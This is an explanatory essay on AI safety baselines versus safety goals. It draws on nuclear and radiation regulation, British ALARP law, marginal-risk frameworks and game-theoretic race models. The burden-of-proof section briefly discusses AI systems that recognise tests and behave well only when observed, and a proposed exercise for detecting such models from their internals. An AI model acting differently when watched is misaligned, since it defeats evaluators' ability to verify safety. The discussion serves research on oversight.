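# Safety as a Baseline Requirement for AI Research and Governance

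## What a safety baseline for AI is

A safety baseline for artificial intelligence (AI) is a minimum that every developer covered by a rule must meet, even if doing so slows development, costs money or reduces performance. One example is "Nobody runs a model before it passes test X." An outsider with the test results and server logs can tell whether a company broke that baseline. It is much harder to show that a company broke a goal such as "We make our models as safe as we can", because "as we can" allows for limits set by budget, release date and competition.

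A safety baseline (or safety floor) is a minimum level or set of safety measures that a developer must meet before it pursues any other aim. A safety goal is a quantity that a developer improves as far as it thinks worthwhile, and may trade against cost, speed or performance. In optimisation terms, a baseline is a constraint, while a goal is one term in the sum to be maximised. A baseline requires nothing more of a developer that meets it, even if a little extra money would greatly improve safety. A goal has no such stopping point, but managers can skip another week of testing if they decide it is not worth the delay, and still hold the goal.

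Many public statements sound like minimum requirements but function as goals. For example, a pledge to "test all models thoroughly before release" is a goal unless someone has also specified the test, the pass mark and who checks the result.

### The five parts of a baseline

*Regulation's Four Core Components* (Cary Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2012) divides any rule into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. For AI, it helps to separate the target from the event that triggers the duty, and the body that writes the rule from the person who checks compliance. A safety baseline can then be described in five parts: who is covered, what triggers the duty, what they must do, who checks, and what follows a breach.

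Under a hypothetical rule, a model passes test X if biologists try 300 times to get usable instructions for a dangerous pathogen out of it and fail every time.

| Part | The invented rule | What goes wrong if the drafters are careless |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any organisation that has trained a model with more than 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | A company splits its training between two subsidiaries, each under the line |
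| What triggers the duty | Someone wants to run a new model for any purpose except the test | With public release as the trigger, staff could use an untested model for a year |
| What they must do | Put the model through test X, and pass | With a duty only to test, a model that fails can go ahead |
| Who checks | An assessor chosen by the regulator repeats 30 of the 300 attempts, picked at random, and reads the server logs | The company marks its own work |
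| What follows a breach | The organisation shuts the model down until it passes, and pays a fine for each day it ran | A fine alone becomes a price |

Without the words "except the test", the slogan "nobody runs a model before it passes test X" is impossible to obey, because testing a model means running it.

The trigger also determines what the rule measures. In Coglianese's example, the same factory owner could face an air pollution limit on each smokestack or on the average across the whole factory. The average limit would allow one stack to be filthy if the others were clean. An AI rule based on the average across a company's models would let one dangerous model through in the same way, so the invented rule applies to each model.

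Industries differ in when the duty to meet safety requirements begins. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an opinion piece that the OECD's AI site published when GPT-4 was new, contrasts cars and aircraft with virus research. Cars and aircraft must meet standards before they are sold, while virus laboratories must meet a biosafety level during the research. The invented rule is closer to the laboratory requirement.

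Suppose the assessor repeats a random 30 of the 300 attempts, and the model behaves the same way as it did the first time. If the company hid ten successful attempts, the sample will include at least one of them about two times in three. If the company hid only one, the assessor will find it one time in ten. Because the sample can miss hidden successes, the rule also gives the assessor the logs.

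Coglianese distinguishes a lump-sum penalty, which is the same for small and large breaches, from a charge that rises with each extra unit of harm, as an emissions tax does. A rising charge gives a polluter a reason to cut emissions further, but it also lets the polluter pay and keep polluting. That is a defect in a safety baseline, because a developer whose model earns more per day than the daily fine can again trade safety for revenue. In that case, only the order to shut the model down keeps the rule a minimum requirement.

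### Process and outcome requirements

A process requirement is a duty to do something, such as test, document or report, whatever the result. An example is "Run test X and send the regulator the results." An outcome requirement is a duty to keep risk or harm below a stated level, by any means. It might read, "Keep the yearly chance that your model helps to cause a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths below one in 100,000."

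The invented rule combines a process, running the test, with an outcome, passing it, though that outcome is achieved only in a test room. The line between process and outcome is often unclear. In a passage from *Wood v. General Motors* (1988) that the Mercatus Center quotes, an American court remarked that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring the car to have lights.

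Outcome requirements target the harm the public cares about and let firms look for the cheapest way to avoid it. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) accept that these requirements are the better choice where a government can measure the outcome, but their advantage shrinks where it cannot. The government could instead prescribe particular equipment or methods, but that works best when firms are similar and their technology changes little. If results are hard to measure and firms also differ, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation, which requires each firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and keep records.

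Their clearest example is meat inspection. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing, pick the points where they could control each hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what they did when they exceeded it. The plants choose their own limits, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

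General-purpose AI meets both conditions, and to a rather greater degree than meat does. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that a regulator can set a performance standard only for problems it can name in advance and test for, and that nobody can list all the uses of a model that does almost anything. They imagine a model that takes orders in a restaurant, where mistakes do little harm, until the owner lets it answer questions about life-threatening allergies. A standard written for taking orders would not cover those answers.

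The risk of catastrophic harm is also hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes that nuclear engineers can often work from historical failure rates of components, whereas AI developers have mostly qualitative judgements and expert estimates. An inspector therefore couldn't check the "one in 100,000" figure above. A lack of disasters wouldn't show that a developer was safe either, because a reckless one might go years without causing one. But an inspector can quickly find out whether a company ran a test and filed the report.

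This is the main reason most AI minimums are process requirements. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum note that some early AI regulation already contains management-based elements. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical duty in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. Developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally and submit quarterly summaries of their assessments.

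A pure process requirement sets a minimum for effort but does not limit risk. In another of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, a Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but does not require them to follow the plan. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could run every required test, write every report and still release a dangerous model.

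*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, whose author worked on European AI standards, proposed a baseline much closer to an outcome. Models should be interpretable (people can predict a model's behaviour from its internal states), boundable (the developer can guarantee that failures stay within a stated probability or range) and corrigible (people can always shut the model down or change its objective). The paper conceded that developers could not yet meet these criteria and proposed halting further model development until they could. Requiring an outcome that nobody knows how to achieve is in practice a ban on development. If its supporters want that, they should defend it as a ban.

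### Three meanings of "baseline"

The word causes trouble because people in AI use it for three different things.

One meaning of "baseline" is a minimum standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a "security requirements baseline" as the minimum requirements an information system needs to keep risk at an acceptable level. But the glossary also gives "baseline" other meanings, including a snapshot of a system's hardware and software at a given moment, and a starting set of security controls that an organisation may adjust.

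A safety baseline can also mean the existing level of risk, against which a developer compares a new model. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to set this baseline. A developer can use the level of risk at a fixed date, such as 2023, or it can measure marginal risk, which is what the new model adds to the risk from everything already available, including competitors' models. A fixed date may put a careful company at a disadvantage when others press ahead. Measuring marginal risk can let total risk build up over successive releases, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each new model may add at most 5% to the risk that exists when it is released. If ten models in a row each add the full 5%, total risk rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every developer has kept to the limit.

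The remaining use comes from experiments, where a baseline is a reference score. Researchers compare a new method with an older one, or a model with people. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that some systems have matched or exceeded "human baselines", which are test scores, not safety duties.

Confusing the minimum standard with the existing level of safety does harm. A company may announce that its model "does not raise risk above the baseline" when it has only shown that rivals' models are about as dangerous. The model could still fail every proposed minimum standard. The Forum itself treats the two as the same when it suggests that developers might commit to safety standards as strict as the current "ecosystem baseline", which would make the minimum depend on what competitors do. From here on, "baseline" and "floor" mean the minimum standard.

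### Developers, models and the terms of the rules

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the frontier as a moving target, with only a handful of developers on it at any time. Its examples in July 2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a fixed threshold for size or training. This keeps the definition current, but someone has to test a model to find out whether a rule applies to it.

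Lawmakers who want a firmer limit often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold in the invented rule. With half the text, it would need 3 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold, though it might be nearly as capable. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger.

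A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the earliest frameworks date from late 2023, and at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common "if-then" structure with two thresholds. If a model reaches a capability that could enable extreme harm, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the company adds safeguards. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

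Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of what people call "open source" AI is only open-weight, because the developer keeps back the training data and the training pipeline. They also stress that a company can release a closed model later but cannot undo the release. Users can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy, and a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. The last line of the invented rule is nearly useless for such a model, because the developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The developer therefore has to meet the minimum safety requirements before release.

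Internal use means running a model inside the organisation that built it, for tests, research or engineering, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this differs from public use. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a public chatbot cannot do. Outsiders see little of internal use, because no customers can complain about the model and no journalists can try it. Charnock and colleagues use a wider definition that includes every model doing privileged work, such as AI research or making training data, even if the company also sells it, because a model on public sale may also be helping to build its successor.

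Large companies dominate AI model development. Over 90% of the notable models of 2025 came from industry, the United Nations University reports, and several of the biggest developers have stopped disclosing their training code and dataset sizes. Research as a whole is more spread out. China leads in publications and citations, while the United States still has the most AI talent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

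The contributors to the World Internet Conference's report include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax, as well as Peking University, the University of Cambridge and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. These categories overlap. Z.AI, the company that wrote the open-weight framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, grew out of technology from Tsinghua University. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested companies' unreleased safeguards by attacking them to find weak points. Small firms, university groups and volunteers seldom train a frontier model from scratch, but they can download and adapt an open-weight one. The largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify.

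## How a minimum differs from a goal to optimise

Suppose a developer has several plans for building and releasing a model. Each plan has some benefit and a probability p of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L, measured in the same units as the benefit. A developer with a safety goal picks the plan with the highest value of benefit − p × L (the benefit minus the expected loss). A developer under a safety baseline first discards every plan whose p is above a limit, then picks the remaining plan with the largest benefit.

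The two rules can give different answers, as three invented plans show:

| Plan | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit minus expected loss if L = 1,000 | Benefit minus expected loss if L = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1% | 90 | −400 |
| B | 80 | 0.1% | 79 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 0.01% | 59.9 | 55 |

If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, a developer optimising the goal chooses A. A limit of 0.2% rules A out, so the developer chooses B, the more profitable of the two plans that meet the limit. If a catastrophe would cost 50,000, a developer optimising the goal chooses C, which is ten times safer than B, even though B already meets the limit. Optimising the goal leads to A when the cost of a catastrophe, L, is below about 2,200, to B when L is between about 2,200 and 22,000, and to C when L is above about 22,000. The goal and the 0.2% limit therefore lead to the same choice only in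 the middle range.

A lot therefore depends on L, and nobody has a good figure for the loss from an AI catastrophe. A company that wants to release plan A has a reason to prefer a low estimate. It may also count only the part of the loss that it would pay itself, which can't be more than the company is worth. A limit takes the choice of L away from the company, but someone still has to estimate p, which is the harder problem.

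### The price implied by a limit

The shadow price of a limit is the benefit a developer gives up when the limit becomes slightly stricter. With only three plans, the shadow price changes in jumps. Tightening the limit from 0.2% to 0.15% doesn't reduce the benefit, because B still passes, but tightening it to 0.09% rules out B and reduces the benefit by 20.

The comparison is easier if the developer can choose any level of risk. The curve benefit = 140 + 20 × log₁₀(p), where p is the probability of catastrophe, runs through all three plans, and each tenfold cut in risk lowers the benefit by 20. At a limit of 0.2% the developer gets a benefit of about 86.0, and at 0.19% about 85.6. The slope at 0.2% is about 4,340 per unit of probability, so a developer with no limit who believed that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 4,340 units of benefit would also choose a risk of 0.2%.

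So any limit that binds is equivalent to a goal with some particular value of L, as long as nothing else changes. But a goal allows more risk when the model becomes more valuable, while a baseline allows no more risk no matter how valuable the model becomes. If the model sells far better than expected and every benefit on the curve rises tenfold, the developer with the goal will accept ten times the risk, 2%. The developer under the limit must stay at 0.2%, and the shadow price rises tenfold.

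A very high shadow price is still worth a regulator's attention, since it may mean the limit is set at the wrong level. A shadow price of zero means the limit doesn't affect the decision. For example, a developer who puts the loss at 50,000 would choose C even without the limit.

A regulator can also combine the rules by requiring developers to choose, from the plans that pass the limit, the one with the highest benefit minus expected loss. In the table, that plan is B if the loss is 1,000 and C if it is 50,000. Nuclear and radiation regulators have worked roughly this way for decades.

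### US nuclear law: adequate protection whatever the cost

The clearest statement of the combined rule is in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, on "backfits", which are safety changes to reactors that already have a licence. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had adopted a regulation under which it would order a backfit only if the change substantially increased protection and the benefit justified the cost. The regulation exempted changes needed to prevent "undue risk", but the NRC told the court that it would weigh costs when deciding whether to tighten the meaning of "undue risk".

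The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that cost should never count in these decisions. The court disagreed but still struck down the rule. It read the Atomic Energy Act as having two tiers. Section 182(a) requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the NRC must decide what this takes and impose it "regardless of costs". Section 161 allows but does not oblige the NRC to demand more, and in this second tier it may use cost-benefit analysis as strictly as it likes. In the first tier, the NRC may not consider cost when it sets the level of protection or when it enforces that level against a particular plant, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty".

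One of the three judges, Williams, declined to join the opinion's discussion of section 182(a), which he regarded as dictum, meaning it was not needed to decide the case. This soon mattered little, because in 1988 the NRC issued an amended rule that barred it from considering cost when ensuring, defining or redefining adequate protection. The court upheld that rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

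As of July 2026, the rule, under the heading *Backfitting* in the Code of Federal Regulations, still had this structure. The NRC "shall always require" any change needed for adequate protection. For anything beyond that, it must show a substantial increase in protection that justifies the direct and indirect costs, including the cost of shutting the plant during the work. Cost can affect how adequate protection is reached, but not whether it is required. If there are several ways to reach it, the operator can normally choose, and if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may take cost into account.

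The NRC's predecessor had explained the logic in a 1973 decision on the Maine Yankee plant, which the court quoted: "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed". The same logic applies to the model that sells better than expected, since demand for it has no effect on how dangerous it is.

The weak point is the word "adequate". The court accepted that it does not mean zero risk and that the NRC has to define it. If the NRC finds a measure too expensive, it can therefore classify that measure as an improvement beyond adequate protection, where the cost test applies, and outsiders would struggle to prove that cost was the reason.

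### Radiation: a limit and a duty to stay well below it

Radiation protection combines a dose limit with a duty to optimise below it. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, works from three principles: an activity must do more good than harm (justification), nobody's dose may exceed a set limit (limitation), and doses under the limit should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (optimisation, or ALARA). In the United States, the limits are 5 rem a year for adult workers and 0.1 rem a year for members of the public. A chest X-ray gives about 0.01 rem.

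Dose limits are paired with a goal of reducing doses further because of the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is entirely safe. If the model is right, a dose just under the limit still carries some risk, and a limit alone would not require anyone to reduce it, even when doing so is cheap.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to delete ALARA from its regulations. It complained that licensees and inspectors had often applied standards of this kind "without a reasonable stopping point", and that companies' spending to avoid a given dose varies widely and is generally far above the NRC's own benchmark. The replacement would be a "graded approach", in which a facility takes specified measures that become stricter as doses near the limit. The NRC expects this to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, a small amount for an industry of that size.

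President Trump had ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider "determinate" limits. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the NRC nevertheless declined to name a dose below which radiation is categorically safe, because the science does not currently support one. The American Institute of Physics reported that the agency would keep using the linear no-threshold model. The proposal therefore drops the duty to optimise even though the NRC still uses the theory that justified it.

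The proposal would also make the limits less absolute. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their total exposure over several years stayed under a cap, and the limits for the public could be varied case by case. The main figures would stay the same, and McDermott (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* that NRC officials said the limits were not changing.

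### The British duty: as low as reasonably practicable

British law takes cost into account in defining an employer's safety duty. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to employees and others "so far as reasonably practicable", as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explains in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. The HSE treats "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as the same test.

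The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case that the HSE quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner weighs the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and can stop reducing the risk only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. The HSE therefore tells companies to adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

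The table shows how this differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With L at 1,000, moving from A to B costs 20 and cuts the expected loss by 9, a cost-to-gain ratio of about 2.2. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the developer stay with A. If a court regarded only ratios above three as gross, the developer would have to move to B. Moving on to C would cost another 20 and cut the expected loss by only 0.9, a ratio of about 22, so the developer could stop at B.

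In the terms used here, the British duty is a safety goal that the law makes compulsory and weights in favour of safety. One advantage over a fixed number is that the duty becomes stricter when safety gets cheaper, without anyone having to amend it. But it gives companies less certainty, because "gross" has no agreed value. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the gross-disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute's wording, according to Nail (2025), a lawyer who writes on health and safety, but regulators kept using the test.

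That may change for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* criticised an overly conservative culture and argued that the government, not individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable. Ministers backed all 47 of its recommendations in March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). They plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. The American and British reforms have similar motives, as critics in both countries thought that the duty to reduce risk had no clear end.

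### Objections to a fixed limit

Critics of absolute limits point out that they ignore what is given up to meet them, and the worked example partly supports this criticism. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, the limit moves the developer from plan A, worth 90, to plan B, worth 79, which reduces the value by 11. But suppose the developer believes the loss would be 1,000 when the true figure is 50,000. The developer would choose A, worth −400, without the limit and B, worth 30, with it, so the limit saves 430. On average, the limit is worth having if the larger figure has more than about a 2.5% chance of being right (11 ÷ 441). A developer who gave both figures their proper weight would reach the same answer without a limit. The case for a limit rests on doubting that developers will do this when a low figure suits them.

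A government can also consider cost when it chooses the limit. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and find that governments commonly weigh a technology's advantages against its dangers when they decide how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear law is stricter, but the protection it requires still falls well short of eliminating risk. A legislature could weigh the costs of an AI limit once, in public, and then refuse to reopen the question for each release.

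A harder version of the cost objection is that safety measures can create other dangers. Kathryn Higley, who heads the American council on radiation protection, told McDermott that full protective equipment and a respirator slow a worker down, and the resulting heat stress may do more harm than a low dose of radiation. An NRC task force chairman complained in 1985 that earlier backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some cases may have made plants less safe. A limit on one kind of harm does not prevent these others, so whoever sets it has to consider them too.

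Another worry is that firms will stop at the minimum. On the curve above, the developer under a limit of 0.2% chooses exactly 0.2%. American radiation workers' average dose has been well below the 5 rem cap, but ALARA was in force throughout, so the low doses do not show what companies would do with only a cap. Higley is concerned that the proposal removes ALARA but leaves the cap at 5 rem, when the international recommendation is an average of 2 rem a year. The NRC had earlier decided not to adopt that figure, partly because workers were already receiving less.

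Doug True, chief nuclear officer at the industry's trade association, promised that companies would not "let everything run up to the limits". The NRC adds that they have a financial reason not to, because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive. This is plausible for reactors but less reassuring for AI, since a model that is somewhat more likely to help a terrorist costs its developer nothing extra from day to day. The remedy is a second duty to go beyond the minimum, as in the American and British systems.

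Companies may also game whatever the regulator measures. A sharp limit makes this worse near the line, because an estimate of 0.21% stops a release and an estimate of 0.19% allows it. Engineers already know the problem from safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They think safety cases for frontier AI risk going this way, since these tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of design decisions throughout development, and that tests such as firing birds at them are only one step.

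Treating safety as a goal to optimise has the same problem, because a developer who maximises benefit minus expected loss also needs an estimate of p and also gains by making that estimate low. In both cases, it helps to have several kinds of evidence that a company would find hard to fake all at once, and an outsider who can check it.

The strongest objection to AI limits is that nobody can measure the risk well enough. Carmakers grade the safety needs of each component by how bad a failure would be, how likely it is to lead to an accident, and how easily the driver could avoid one. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* argued in the GPT-4 era that this analysis does not work for language models, partly because engineers cannot divide them into components and study each one's failures. It proposed treating ignorance as a reason for strictness, as laboratories do when they handle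 a virus of unknown lethality at the highest biosafety level until they know more.

Radiation is a useful comparison, because regulators set dose limits without knowing what low doses do. About 20% of Americans can expect to die of solid cancers, so epidemiologists cannot pick out the few extra deaths that very low doses might cause. In 1991 the NRC assumed, as a matter of policy, the linear model, in which risk is proportional to dose. It set the limit for workers so that their risk of a fatal cancer from the job would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries. This was workable because a badge on a worker's coat can measure the dose, even when nobody can measure the harm. AI has no equivalent of the badge yet. Test scores come closest, but their relation to catastrophe is much less certain. For now, an outcome limit for AI can guide a regulator's judgement, but regulators can't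 measure compliance with it as they can with a dose limit.

### Who has to prove that the risk is low

When nobody knows p, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose experts' estimates of p for a plan range from 0.05% to 1%, and the limit is 0.2%. The developer can go ahead if the regulator must prove that the plan exceeds the limit, but not if the developer must prove that the plan meets it.

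*Affirmative safety*, a 2024 paper on high-risk AI, argues that a regulator should name categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and that developers should have to show that their activities stay below all of them. Its illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for serious harm from misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

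These figures don't specify a period. By contrast, Behrens and Özcan give the American threshold for damage to a reactor core as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per model per year is a very different requirement from the same limit over a model's lifetime, or for the whole industry. With 20 models in use for five years each, the yearly limit per model would allow a total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

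Such figures are also far beyond what testing can establish. In the invented rule of the previous section, a model passed after 300 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of it had failed. If those attempts were a fair sample, they would give 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1% per attempt. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success, and the result would still measure how often the model gives dangerous answers, not how often disasters occur.

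A model that behaves well only when observed could pass any number of tests, and *Affirmative safety* cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The paper therefore asks for evidence about a model's internal workings and training as well as its outputs. In one proposed exercise, developers would train some models to follow instructions honestly and others to do so only when they believe someone is watching. The developers would then have to tell the two kinds apart using only the models' internals, in cases where the outputs are identical. In 2024 the paper conceded that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen such a safety argument.

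In all the precedents, the burden of proof is on the company. Nuclear operators must show that their plants are safe. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), the House of Lords treated it as the defendant's task to show that removing a risk was not reasonably practicable, given how likely the danger was and what it would cost to eliminate.

American law also prevents a company from using money it has already spent as an argument for a licence. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered the case of a power company building a reactor before the regulator had finally found it safe to operate. Unions objected that the regulator would find it hard to refuse a licence after so much investment. The Court replied that the company was building at its own risk and that "all its funds may go for naught". Under a true baseline, an AI developer likewise could not use the cost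 of a large training run as a reason to release the model.

Because there is no accepted way to demonstrate that a model meets a threshold as low as 1 in 100,000, putting the burden on developers would force an honest regulator to refuse every advanced model. Until the science improves, a workable version would need either a looser threshold or a list of evidence that the regulator will accept instead, though such a list would turn the outcome requirement back into a process requirement.

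### Limits that depend on what rivals do

A fixed limit stays where the regulator set it, but a marginal-risk limit depends on other companies. A marginal-risk limit allows risk creep and also lets one careless developer loosen the standard for everybody.

Suppose a rival's chatbot gives dangerous help in 20 of every 100 attempts, and a careful company's chatbot does so in 1. If the careful company weakens its safeguards until its chatbot helps in 19, it can argue that it has added very little risk because an attacker could already use the rival's. That argument may well be correct, but other companies could use it to justify weakening their safeguards too.

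The Frontier Model Forum has described how its members' safety frameworks, as of about 2025, took account of existing tools and other developers' conduct. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared a model with what people could already do using available tools. Anthropic made its first assessment of a model's dangers against a fixed 2023 baseline, so a rival's later release could not make those dangers look smaller. Anthropic could still reconsider the safeguards it required if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent ones, as long as its own remained more conservative. OpenAI had a similar clause, but it also had to announce any change publicly and confirm that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google warned that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

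The condition of staying more careful than the competitor helps when two companies both follow it, because neither can then lower its standards to the other's level. But if even one competitor without such a condition lowers its standards, the rest may lower theirs to just above that level.

Companies have a real argument for these clauses. A developer that keeps to a fixed limit while a rival ignores it loses customers, and the public may be hardly any safer. A regulator can address this by holding the rival to the same limit, which a company cannot do. But if a marginal-risk test counts open-weight models as tools already available, a single dangerous release loosens the test for as long as people keep copies.

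## What models of competition predict when a minimum is imposed

Whether a minimum protects careful companies from careless rivals depends on who must follow it and how strict it is. Economists and game theorists have built several models of the problem, and the best known is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no direct effect because the losers never finish.

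A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each sets its safety level at μ/(en), or at 1 if that exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) increases, and rises as skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a larger μ).

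If every team's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

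With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60.0% |
| Its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

In this model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Giving teams more information usually does too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety to almost nothing. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

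### A minimum in a two-team race

A simplified two-team case shows what a minimum standard would do, though the paper does not study such standards. Both teams' capabilities are known, neither team values a rival's win (e = 1), the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability, and ties go to the leader.

With no minimum, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.25, the rival could win by dropping to just under 0.05. The rival would then have less than a 5% chance of success, but it would get nothing if it lost.

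If both teams must meet a minimum safety level of 0.3, the rival can't go below it, so the leader can raise its own level to 0.5 and still win. The risk then falls to 50%. If the same minimum applies only to the leader, the rival wins with a safety level of about 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%.

| Who must meet the 0.3 minimum | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
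| Both teams | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Leader only | Rival | 0.1 | 90% |
| Rival only | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |

The minimum affects the outcome only by constraining the losing team. When it applies to both teams, the leader is well above it and would choose the same safety level if exempt. Someone who looked only at the leader might conclude that the minimum was unnecessary.

A minimum imposed only on the leader does the most harm when it is low. If the minimum m is above 0.2, the rival wins at a safety level of about m − 0.2, which is worse than having no rule if m is below 0.4. At m = 0.6, the rival wins at a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60%, compared with 80% under no rule. Applying the same minimum to both teams would cut the risk to 20%.

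These results depend on a winner-takes-all race in which the higher score always wins, teams can trade safety for speed one for one, and teams think losing is as bad as a disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.4 without any rule, and a minimum of 0.3 on the leader alone would do no harm.

### Rivals that slow down too

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint by one company. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and moving faster makes a firm more likely, but not certain, to be first. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

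Adding firms still makes the race riskier. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect building the AI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them even if they stayed out. This gives firms a selfish reason to ask for common rules.

In an illustrative example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs each spend 50% of their computing power on making models more capable and 5% on safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the others cut capability research only to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three slowed to that pace, the risk would fall to 6%.

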